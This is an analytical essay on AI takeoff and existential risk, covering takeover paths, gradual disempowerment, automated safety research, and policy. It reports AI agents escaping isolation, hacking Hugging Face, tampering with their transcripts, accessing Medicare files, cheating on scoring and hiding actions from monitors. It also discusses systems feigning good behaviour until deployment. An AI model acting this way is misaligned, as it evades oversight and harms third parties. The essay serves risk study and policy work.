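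A flawed system might also shape its successors. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of later ones, and Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all those that follow. An AI that writes its successor's training data, builds the tests and reviews the code has several ways to do this. Even without sabotage, small errors could accumulate. To take an invented example, if each generation had a 95% chance of passing on its aims intact, the chance that they would survive twenty generations would be only 36%. The chance per generation need not depend on speed, but a fast takeoff might leave little time to examine any of the systems. Twenty generations would take five years at one every three months, whereas a fast takeoff might fit them into a few months.

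### Which disasters would be permanent?

Chan and colleagues divide the dangers of an intelligence explosion into three groups. AI capabilities could advance faster than society's defences, people could lose control of AI systems, and powerful people could escape the checks on what they do. The harm from each could range from a bad decade to an existential catastrophe, depending on whether people could recover.

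*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites an argument that a permanent collapse of civilisation is possible but extremely improbable. A disaster therefore counts as existential only if some particular feature of it prevents recovery.

Biology is the clearest case of capabilities advancing faster than defences. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject recipients one at a time. The gap could be smaller in computer security, where attack and defence might both move at machine speed. The order of discoveries also matters, because a model skilled in biology might be developed before adequate safeguards against its misuse.

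MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that one insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. Much greater industrial capacity could produce much larger nuclear arsenals. They think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely with today's weapons, but would be far more likely with orders of magnitude more. New technology could also make war more tempting. For example, a country that expected a rival to build an effective missile defence system might attack before the system was finished.

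Any of these could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave enough survivors to rebuild. A pandemic would be existential only if it also reached isolated communities, or if the pathogen persisted in the environment and kept killing. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention "mirrored" bacteria. Natural immune systems have little defence against them, and they might be harder to outlast than any natural disease. Weapons would also cause permanent loss if an enemy kept using them against the survivors, but then the danger would come partly from whoever controlled them.

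People could begin to lose control of AI by losing the skills needed to oversee it. Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less AI research, they will have fewer opportunities to find faults and less of the expertise needed to fix them. Nobody yet knows how to make AI oversee other AI reliably. More capable versions of the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 might keep running on computers their operators don't control and form networks that people could not easily shut down.

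Such a network could cause a global catastrophe, but people could recover if they could still cut off its electricity, replace the infected machines and train new systems. The loss would be permanent if AI killed everyone, or if it ran and defended its own power stations and chip factories so well that people could never take them back. In the second case, people might live comfortably, but they would have no say in humanity's future.

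The third group of dangers could arise even if AI did exactly what its users asked. Courts, elections and alliances restrain powerful people only while nobody can vastly outmanoeuvre everyone else. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming might strike first. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that loyal machines would remove this dependence. They expect that people could seize power with AI before AI could seize it alone, because the machines would be helping people who already had some power.

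Dictatorships usually end when supporters desert, foreign enemies win, or a ruler dies and successors change course. A permanent one would have to prevent all of this. Machines that follow orders could replace the supporters, and a single world government would have no foreign enemies. To keep successors from changing course, the regime could store its values in AI systems and copy them unchanged.

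Even a small yearly chance of failure adds up over time. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has about a 37% chance of lasting a century, but less than one chance in twenty thousand of lasting a millennium. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk below one in a million. A dictatorship could be very stable by historical standards and still fall far short of this. It might still cause an existential catastrophe quickly by doing something its successors could not undo, such as exterminating most of humanity and leaving the rest unable to rebuild.

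The table gives some of the other "grand challenges" that MacAskill and Moorhouse list, with the condition under which each would become permanent.

| Challenge | What could go wrong | Recoverable unless |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | People create vast numbers of conscious AI systems and treat them like factory-farmed chickens | Those who profit can block reform for ever |
| Space | The first country or company to expand into space takes most of its resources | The first settlers can always defend what they take, and use it badly |
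| Competition | Countries that take shortcuts on safety and ethics get ahead, and others copy them | The least scrupulous gain power that nobody can take back |
| Binding commitments | Machines enforce treaties or threats that everyone later regrets | Nobody can release the machines from their orders |
| Collective reasoning | AI persuasion spreads falsehoods, or people become too suspicious to accept good arguments | The confusion prevents people from stopping some other permanent loss |
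| Waste heat | Fusion plants producing half as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight warm it by tens of degrees | The heat destroys civilisation before anyone turns them off |

Under Greaves's definition, a loss is existential only if it removes a large fraction of the future's expected value, so a permanent loss may not qualify. An unfair division of the stars, for example, might last for billions of years and still leave everyone with excellent lives. Most of these problems would meet the definition only in their worst forms.

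MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree with the common view that aligned superintelligence, which would share human aims, could solve all other problems, so people need to work only on alignment now. One reason is that some dangers would arrive before superintelligence. If a small group seized power with moderately capable AI, the superintelligence that came later would work for them. Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share.

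### From intelligence to power

All of these dangers depend on an AI turning superior thinking into power over the physical world, which could take a long time. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress very much, because running experiments, getting specialised materials through supply chains and complying with regulations all take time.

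MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a large acceleration anyway. In their model, making a century of technological progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, even with ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work. They conservatively forecast that research effort will grow ten-million-fold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers. To allow for shortages of equipment and slow experiments, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which is still far below their forecast. They argue that AI could choose experiments very carefully, learn more from old data, and replace some experiments with simulations.

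But that allowance for physical obstacles is a guess, and the measure is an average over all fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse say there could be a century's worth of progress overall even if medicine did not advance at all, as long as mathematics and computer science advanced enough. This is a reasonable way to measure science but not military power, because a century of progress in mathematics would not produce any drones.

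Building things on a large scale would require robots that make more robots, as in the full-stack explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to start fairly gradually, after which industrial output might double every few years or even every few months. Suppose machines needed a thousand times their initial number of robots to run power stations, mines and chip factories without people. Reaching that number would take about ten years if the robots doubled every year, or about two and a half years if they doubled every three months.

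This delay matters most for a takeover by AI itself. A superintelligence that killed everyone while people still ran the power grid would soon lose its electricity. If it wanted to survive, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, it would have a strong reason to keep people alive until robots could replace them. It might spend those years being helpful, and people who trusted it might build the robots themselves. The delay would give people time to act, but they might not realise they needed to.

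A machine could also try to take over what people have already built. It could steal money, break into computers or persuade people to work for it. This would be much quicker than building its own industry, but Thorstad thinks nobody has yet shown in enough detail how such abilities would lead to an existential catastrophe. He is right, because control of a bank or even an army is still far from permanent control of the world. Other people would resist, and the machine would still depend on human labour.

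People who used AI to seize power would have less need to wait, since the factories and weapons already exist and many of the people who run them already take orders. Someone who released an engineered virus would need only a laboratory, because the virus would multiply by itself. Physical delays therefore offer the most protection against a sudden takeover by machines and the least against a pandemic. These delays would also slow defenders, who would have to manufacture masks, vaccines and air-cleaning equipment while the virus spread.

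### Can automated safety research keep up?

Machines that speed up work on AI capabilities could speed up safety work too. If both became ten times as fast, each advance in capability would get as much safety research as before, and the danger from speed would be much smaller. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI can do safety research on ten known faults of language models, including deceiving users, agreeing with users' mistakes, seeking power, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

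For each fault, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read about earlier methods, proposed one of its own, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, and the agents shared what they had learned and tried again. The rules prohibited copying answers from a stronger model. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

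The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they covered seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of about six hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a fair contest, because the people had only one attempt, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. They also gave some groups of agents human ideas as a starting point, and those groups did no better than the ones that chose their own.

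A smaller trial more closely resembled a possible takeoff, in which one AI would train a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After 60 hours and more than fifty attempts, the best result scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. The best method used only about 2,400 examples, although the unfinished model had already had some training relevant to alignment. This is encouraging, but if a weaker model can improve a stronger one with so little data, a misaligned model might be able to corrupt one with just as little.

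These experiments do not show that AI can align a superintelligence. They cover ten faults that people had already identified and knew how to measure. If nobody has noticed a fault, there is no test for it, and the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo them. They also didn't test research whose results are hard for people to judge, such as finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers.

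Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and reviewed the suspected cases, so the reviewer may have shared the agents' blind spots. The agents made little effort to avoid detection, and a more determined system might tamper with the scoring or select only its favorable results.

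Safety work may also be harder to speed up than capability work. Half-hour training runs let the agents try hundreds of ideas, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only after a system has worked alone for days, so each trial would take much longer. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. People may also want to do more of the safety work themselves, including deciding whether to trust a new system. If machines did 95% of capability research and 80% of safety research, ten times as fast as people, capability research would run about seven times as fast as before and safety research less than four times.

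## Could AI cause an existential catastrophe without a singularity?

In the Bostrom–Yudkowsky argument, AI improves so quickly that one machine gets too far ahead for anyone to stop it. Without an intelligence explosion there may be no such machine, but people could still permanently lose control of their future. AI systems might take power gradually, or people might hand it over because machines do the work better and more cheaply.

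### Many machines that seek power

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives an argument with six premises, each of which takes the earlier ones as given. It concerns AI systems that outdo the best people at some kind of work that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans, carry them out, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. The premises are that by 2070:

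1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth in total.
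5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six of his premises would come true at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. He deliberately avoids assuming a jump in capability, an explosive feedback loop or a single leader, so the systems he describes could arrive after decades of steady progress.

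One reason to accept the third premise is that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about a system's aims. A system that will have more influence once it is in use has a reason to behave well until then. If developers penalise it for lying, it may learn only to avoid the lies they can detect.

People might use such systems despite doubts about them. Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines and plan election campaigns for anyone who gives them food and entertainment. During a pandemic the pressure to use them would be enormous, and politicians who refused their help would lose to rivals who accepted it. As people came to rely on them for more and more, some of the chimpanzees would probably find a chance to take power.

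Gradual progress weakens the fifth premise more than the others. Carlsmith thinks people might well catch and contain the early failures, and a frightening one could lead to new laws or even a worldwide ban on some systems. He notes that accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that people have refrained from cloning humans. His argument therefore needs failures that keep getting worse even after people notice them. This could happen if companies that paid for safer systems lost business to companies that didn't, or if systems behaved well for years after their release because misbehaving was not yet worth the risk of getting caught.

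### Getting what we can measure

Christiano, who expected a continuous takeoff, warned in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", which could cause "a slow-rolling catastrophe" (quoted in Kulveit, Douglas et al., *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025).

For example, a health service might reward an AI manager for keeping waiting lists short. The manager could do this by treating patients sooner or by making the lists harder to join. Human managers also make lists harder to join, but doctors and patients notice and complain. If AI also handled the complaints, wrote the reports and advised the minister, every figure could improve for years while people's health got worse. If many such systems ran companies, schools and police forces, society would become increasingly effective at pursuing the wrong goals.

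The second half of Christiano's picture is closer to Carlsmith's. Training, like competition between firms or species, can favour patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence. These patterns might come to dominate a system and cause a sudden breakdown. So even if AI improved slowly for decades, the catastrophe could still be quick.

Organisations have always used bad measures, and they usually replace them when the harm becomes obvious. Bad measures pose an existential risk only if people lose the ability to notice the harm or to do anything about it. Kulveit and colleagues explain how that might happen.

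### Gradual disempowerment

At present, economies, cultures and governments give people a fair amount of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues find two reasons for this. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without people, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could run without people.

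Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. People earn money because they are useful, and firms make what people want because people have money to spend. If AI could do nearly every job better, a firm that insisted on human managers would fall behind its competitors, and investors would move their money elsewhere. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make replacing human workers even more attractive. As wages shrank, firms would have less reason to produce things for people.

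In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. A decade of rising pay early on would therefore not show that workers were safe.

Culture depends on people in a similar way. Beliefs have so far needed people to hold them and pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This limit would no longer apply if AI systems wrote, chose and spread most stories and ideas. A small example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

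States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has often pushed rulers to educate their people and grant them rights. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies, and whose police and officials were machines, would need its citizens even less.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome for each system.

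| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People are richer than before, but most production serves AI systems | AI-run firms outbid people for land, energy and materials, and people can't afford necessities |
| Culture | Human art flourishes in a small niche, while AI makes most of what people read and watch | Ideas that harm people spread among machines, and people can't understand or resist them |
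| States | Elections continue, but AI systems draft the laws and advise the politicians | The state serves its own survival and treats citizens as a threat or a nuisance |

People could become richer while their share of the economy shrank. If human incomes doubled while the whole economy grew a hundredfold, people would receive only 2% of all income. Whether this was an existential catastrophe on Greaves's definition would depend on how the other 98% was used. It might support great numbers of happy conscious beings, or vast computing projects of no value to anyone. People would have little power to choose between these uses, and might not be able to protect their own 2%.

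People could try to use one system to correct another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would keep people fed, but they would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such remedies often move the problem to another system instead of solving it.

People might be able to own the machines and live on the profits, but Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is weaker than it seems. Although the aristocrats lost their dominance, most of them did not go hungry, because courts continued to protect their property. Ownership might therefore save people from absolute disempowerment for as long as governments enforced it, so the argument still depends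 on whether governments would.

All of these steps could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked and none sought power. That makes the scenario harder to prevent by better training alone. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. They suggest measuring how many decisions AI makes, requiring people to make the most important ones, and taxing AI revenue, but a country that did these things alone might lose ground to others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a similar route, from the widespread use of AI through lost jobs to unmet basic needs, and places much of the prevention after companies have deployed their systems.

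### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. In his view, they contain only feedback that makes matters worse and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them and organise. He borrows the image of technology as an open door that people may or may not choose to walk through.

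Jedlička argues that even the expectation of superintelligence could produce strikes, bans, panic or war, much as a bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. He calls such a break in history a "social singularity". It could happen without an intelligence explosion, and perhaps without any AI much better than today's.

The objection makes it seem less likely that people would lose power without resisting. Those who lost their jobs would still have votes for some time, and they would probably use them. But the scenarios do include opposition, contrary to the objection. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, regulation and redistribution, and argue that competition would gradually weaken them. They quote research on rivalry between states which concludes that "what is effective becomes mandatory" whether or not it is good for people. They also expect AI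 to help governments predict and suppress unrest. Resistance would therefore have the best chance early on, while employers and armies still needed people. Conflict could also be dangerous, since a war over AI might do more harm than the loss of power it prevented.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

People often picture an existential catastrophe as one terrible event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until an event triggers an irreversible collapse.

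Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fakes have made it almost impossible to agree on facts, governments watch everyone, and criminals can break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people won't cooperate because they no longer trust any official source, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society without these earlier problems might have survived the same blackout.

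By the end of Kasirzadeh's scenario, civilisation has stopped working, whereas in gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, civilisation keeps working but no longer serves people. Both are what Grey and Segerie call systemic risks, which can arise without any single AI system behaving badly and for which nobody is clearly responsible.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. This gives good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but little reason to expect it to last. The pandemic reached almost every country, and the world recovered. The main difficulty for the accumulative hypothesis, as for pandemics and wars in general, is showing that a collapse would be permanent.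 The hypothesis is more convincing as an account of how societies might become too weak to deal with something worse, such as an engineered disease or machines that seek power.

### Three hurdles

Thorstad, whose objections to explosive growth appear above, welcomes attempts to argue for existential risk without assuming such growth. But he thinks these arguments face three hurdles that Bostrom's original argument avoided.

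If powerful AI emerges slowly, other projects have time to compete and people have time to react, so it is harder to see how one system could dominate the world. Carlsmith replies that a catastrophe does not require a single dominant system. No one person or country rules the Earth, yet chimpanzees have no say in what happens to it. People would be in a similar position if nearly all the most capable AI systems sought power in unintended ways and produced most of the world's scientific and economic growth.

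That overcomes the hurdle as Thorstad states it, but rivals could still protect people by keeping one another in check. How well they would do so depends on whether they fail together. Suppose that ten companies each have a 20% chance of building a system with dangerous aims. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten build one is about one in ten million. It could be almost 20% if every company uses the same training method with the same hidden fault. Even then, the systems might fight one another instead of uniting against people, though the fighting could still harm people badly. Gradual disempowerment avoids this difficulty because competition between AI systems drives it.

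Anyone who argues for existential risk without assuming a superintelligence that can do almost anything also has to explain how AI with more ordinary abilities could gain enough power. Carlsmith lists possible means, including hacking, money, persuasion, control of automated factories and access to weapons. Thorstad's complaint about missing detail applies here too, and Carlsmith himself says that moving from seeking power to keeping it is far from trivial.

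A better reply is that people may give AI power that it could not have seized. Luuk distinguishes what an agent can achieve through intelligence from what it can achieve through knowledge and through control, meaning the actions it has the permission and means to take. An agent with enough control can have enormous effects without being very intelligent, as some human rulers have shown. An AI system in charge of a power grid, for example, could shut the grid down without outwitting anyone.

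If the danger comes from control that people hand over, as this reply claims, they can also refuse to hand it over. In one set of Luuk's simulations, a superintelligent agent in a digital setting made discoveries 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but the advantage fell to 2.8 times when some of the steps required slow authorisation. So the hurdle of power mostly remains. Carlsmith has to show that people would keep using systems they had reason to fear. Kulveit and colleagues have to show that AI could replace people in physical work as well as office work, and that nobody would take control back in time.

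Finally, the argument must show that the problem is urgent. If the danger is far off, safety work based on today's systems might be useless for later ones, just as work on the rule-based programs of the 1980s would be of little use for language models. Later generations would also know more and have more money to spend on the problem.

However, a takeoff could count as slow on Christiano's output-doubling test and still begin this decade. AI systems already do a substantial part of the research at one leading company, so people can study the problem in systems that may be direct ancestors of the dangerous ones. Leaving disempowerment to later generations is also a problem because, although they would be richer and better informed, they would have less power to change course. Urgency is now the easiest of the three hurdles to clear, but it is still a good reason to prefer work that would remain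 useful if the technology changed, such as building institutions that can monitor AI and limit what it controls.

### Is slower safer?

Slower progress gives people more time to learn from failures. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to make clumsier attempts to gain power, which people could catch and study. If years passed between these attempts and the arrival of much stronger systems, researchers could look for their cause and governments could pass laws.

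But warnings alone don't solve the problem. Carlsmith points out that developers might correct a system's behaviour without changing its goals. More capable systems would also be better at judging which misbehaviour people would detect, so the warnings could stop while the danger grew. And some companies might go ahead knowing the risk. He compares this to climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions have continued.

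One argument against going slowly is that it would expose humanity for longer to other dangers, the state risks that add up every year. Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell make a version of this argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They assume that the yearly risk of existential catastrophe depends on how advanced technology is and on how much consumption society gives up for safety. They find that faster growth may raise the yearly risk at first, but typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

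This result has two explanations. First, faster growth means less time at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity must pass through a stage with a risk of 0.5% a year. The total risk is about 39% if the stage lasts a hundred years, but about 22% if growth is twice as fast and the stage lasts fifty. Second, growth makes people richer, so they give up less well-being when they spend more on safety, and they have a better future to protect. If society chooses its safety spending well, the yearly risk rises with technology for a while and then falls.

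The result depends on where the risk comes from. If it comes from introducing each new technology (a step risk), moving twice as fast doubles the yearly risk to 1%, and the total over fifty years is again about 39%. If haste also makes each step more dangerous, so that the yearly risk triples, the total is about 53%. An intelligence explosion looks more like this last case, because it would speed up capabilities more than safeguards. Competing companies and governments may also spend far less on safety than a wise society would. The model is therefore a good argument against slowing all technology, but a weak argument for hurrying superintelligence.

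Delaying AI also means that some people who would have lived longer with its help will die sooner. This matters a great deal to anyone who counts only people already alive, as Bostrom does in his comparison with risky surgery. For someone who also counts later generations, even a modest reduction in the chance of existential catastrophe matters much more than a delay of ten or twenty years.

More time also lets more companies and countries catch up. If each developer has an independent 2% chance of releasing a system that causes a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 6% with three developers and about 45% with thirty. The risk may depend more on the least careful developer than on the average one. But a developer with many rivals is less likely to end up ruling the world than one with none, so a slower pace may reduce the risk of dictatorship while increasing the risk of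 accidents and misuse.

Slower AI progress has mixed effects on the risk of gradual disempowerment. It gives people more time to protect their influence while they still have it. But if AI took a fifth of all jobs in one year, the shock would probably dominate every election, whereas the same loss spread over twenty years might never prompt enough people to act at the same time.

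## Would there be time to notice an intelligence explosion and respond?

People can stop a dangerous change only if they notice it, decide what to do, and act before the damage is permanent. Takeoff speed determines how far AI advances during this response time. Suppose a government needs twelve weeks to respond. At the ordinary pace of progress, it would be dealing with systems twelve weeks more advanced than the ones that alarmed it, but at ten times that pace, the gap would be more than two years of ordinary progress.

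Even slow institutions would have several chances to respond to a takeoff that lasted decades. If it lasted minutes, nobody could respond in time, so only earlier precautions would help. The scenarios with the most evidence behind them last months or years, so responding a few weeks sooner could matter a great deal.

### How long people took in 2026

AI agents repeatedly took unauthorised actions in 2026, and in one case their developer took days to find out. In July, OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own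 agents on 20 July, nine days after it began, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

Another incident took much longer to discover. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The public can also be slow to learn what a company is doing. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. The table shows how much ordinary AI progress would fit into each delay if AI were advancing faster.

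| Delay | Length | At twice the ordinary pace | At ten times the ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start of the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI traced it | 9 days | 18 days | 3 months |
| From the opening of the Medicare files until OpenAI told the government | 12 weeks | 5.5 months | 2.3 years |
| From the restart of training until OpenAI announced it | 22 days | 6 weeks | 7 months |

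Even when a fix exists, it may not reach the people who need it. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February, without knowing it was a security risk. They released no new version at the time, so systems that relied on the tool remained exposed for months.

These delays are only weak evidence about how quickly people would notice an intelligence explosion. Staff would see first hand that research had sped up, even if outsiders did not, while a break-in by an agent can go unseen by everyone. The sample is also tiny and leaves out any incidents that nobody has discovered, so the true average delay may be longer.

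Future delays could be shorter, because OpenAI has tightened its security and AI monitors can read transcripts far faster than people can. But they could also be longer, because more capable agents might be better at hiding. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. Investigators could also easily overlook a serious incident because there are so many to review. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused any harm.

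We also can't infer much from the dates about how long a hard decision would take. Once OpenAI knew what its agents had done, it could stop them on its own authority and without giving up much. To stop an intelligence explosion, a company or government would have to give up an enormous commercial or military advantage, and it might argue about that for much longer than nine days.

### Warning signs

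The simplest sign to watch is the share of AI research that AI does. Companies can track it every month, and at Anthropic it has risen quickly. But a high share wouldn't mean that research was accelerating if bottlenecks held up the rest of the work. Research could also accelerate while the share was still low, if the few tasks AI did were the ones that had been holding up everything else.

A sustained twofold acceleration would be more direct evidence, but confirming it takes a long time. METR's estimate for Anthropic used about a year of data and still ranged from 1.5 to 2.8. Under Chan and colleagues' assumptions about a fully automated laboratory, progress would go from twice its initial speed to ten times in less than eight months. If extra researchers helped less than assumed, the same step would take ten to twenty months. In the fastest case, progress would already have reached ten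 times its initial speed by the time a year of data had confirmed the first doubling.

This sign could also be a false alarm if the speed-up turned out to be a one-time jump. If METR is right, Anthropic has already reached the threshold, but governments had not agreed beforehand how to respond when a company reached it.

Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the initial training of a model and for later reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check. If the time between generations fell from six months to six weeks, outsiders would learn that the loop could run much faster. But generation times don't measure how much each generation improves. If every generation took three months and brought a larger gain than the last, capability would grow faster and faster while the reported time stayed the same. Improvements to the tools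 around a model are also hard to count, since they may not come in distinct generations.

Chan and colleagues also want figures on how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, which would help economists estimate the returns to research effort. Most of this information exists only inside the companies, which use new systems internally before releasing them. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must measure.

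### Why past returns cannot settle the question

Even with perfect data on AI progress so far, nobody could tell whether growth would explode, meaning head towards a mathematical singularity. As Ord points out, that also depends on returns at levels of capability no AI has reached yet.

For example, suppose each improvement in a company's AI has brought smaller gains than the last because people still have to approve every experiment. The measurements suggest progress is fizzling out. Then the company lets AI approve the experiments, and progress takes off. At another company, several years of acceleration could end when generation times reached their minimum. Both companies could have accurate measurements and still make bad forecasts if they assumed the same pattern would continue.

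Ord still counts such measurements as evidence. If the pace of progress has risen more than in proportion to capability, an explosion is more likely than if it has risen less. He would also look at whether this relationship is getting stronger and how far generation times could still fall. But small differences near the threshold are almost impossible to detect. In the simple growth equation, a feedback exponent of 1.05 leads to a mathematical singularity, while one of 0.95 does not. After an eightfold gain in capability, the percentage growth rate would be 11% higher than at the start in the first case and 10% lower in the second. METR's range is far too wide to distinguish the two cases.

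Governments can act without first knowing whether growth will explode. Even a steady speed-up could leave them very little time to respond, and they can measure the current speed much more easily than they can predict how growth will change.

### Deciding in advance

Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence comes in. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that the 22 authors wrote in a personal capacity, so their recommendations do not commit the companies where some of them work. Chan and colleagues have three priorities.

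One option is for governments to find out what is happening inside AI companies. They could require standard reports on research automation and on incidents involving internal systems. They could also have independent evaluators test systems before a company uses them internally, or place auditors inside the company, as American regulators do at nuclear plants. These measures would mainly help detect problems sooner.

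The second is to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. A company might have to meet safety conditions before continuing, or keep its capability gains in each period below a limit. Governments and data centre operators could prepare procedures for pausing particular research workloads without shutting down everything else. Countries could share incident reports, negotiate agreements, and run war games to practise decisions they might later have to make within days.

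The third priority is to help society adapt. Chan and colleagues propose better medical defences against engineered diseases, AI tools that help officials work faster, and emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control. They also want citizens to have AI systems that can detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI by the state. This last proposal matters because a government could abuse emergency powers, for example by using a badly designed pause to stop every company except one it favoured.

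People could also gain time by slowing the dangerous process. The compulsory waits for authorisation in Luuk's simulations slow highly capable agents most, because they lose so little time to anything else. If a job takes one agent a hundred days and another ten, adding a ten-day wait for approvals to both reduces the faster agent's advantage from ten times to five and a half. Luuk recommends restricting what agents can do and find out, and adding physical steps to digital processes. This seems practical for a power grid or a biology laboratory, but it would be harder to impose on AI research, where much of the work is digital and the company approving each step may be in a hurry.

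### Calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the United States government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Because the letter asks for the ability to slow down, even someone who saw no need for a slowdown yet could have signed it as a precaution.

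Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, AI's growing part in building its successors and the Hugging Face attack had changed his mind. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable misaligned agents might create hard-to-remove networks of infected computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

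He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators permanent access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step, and OpenAI said that it would do the same.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

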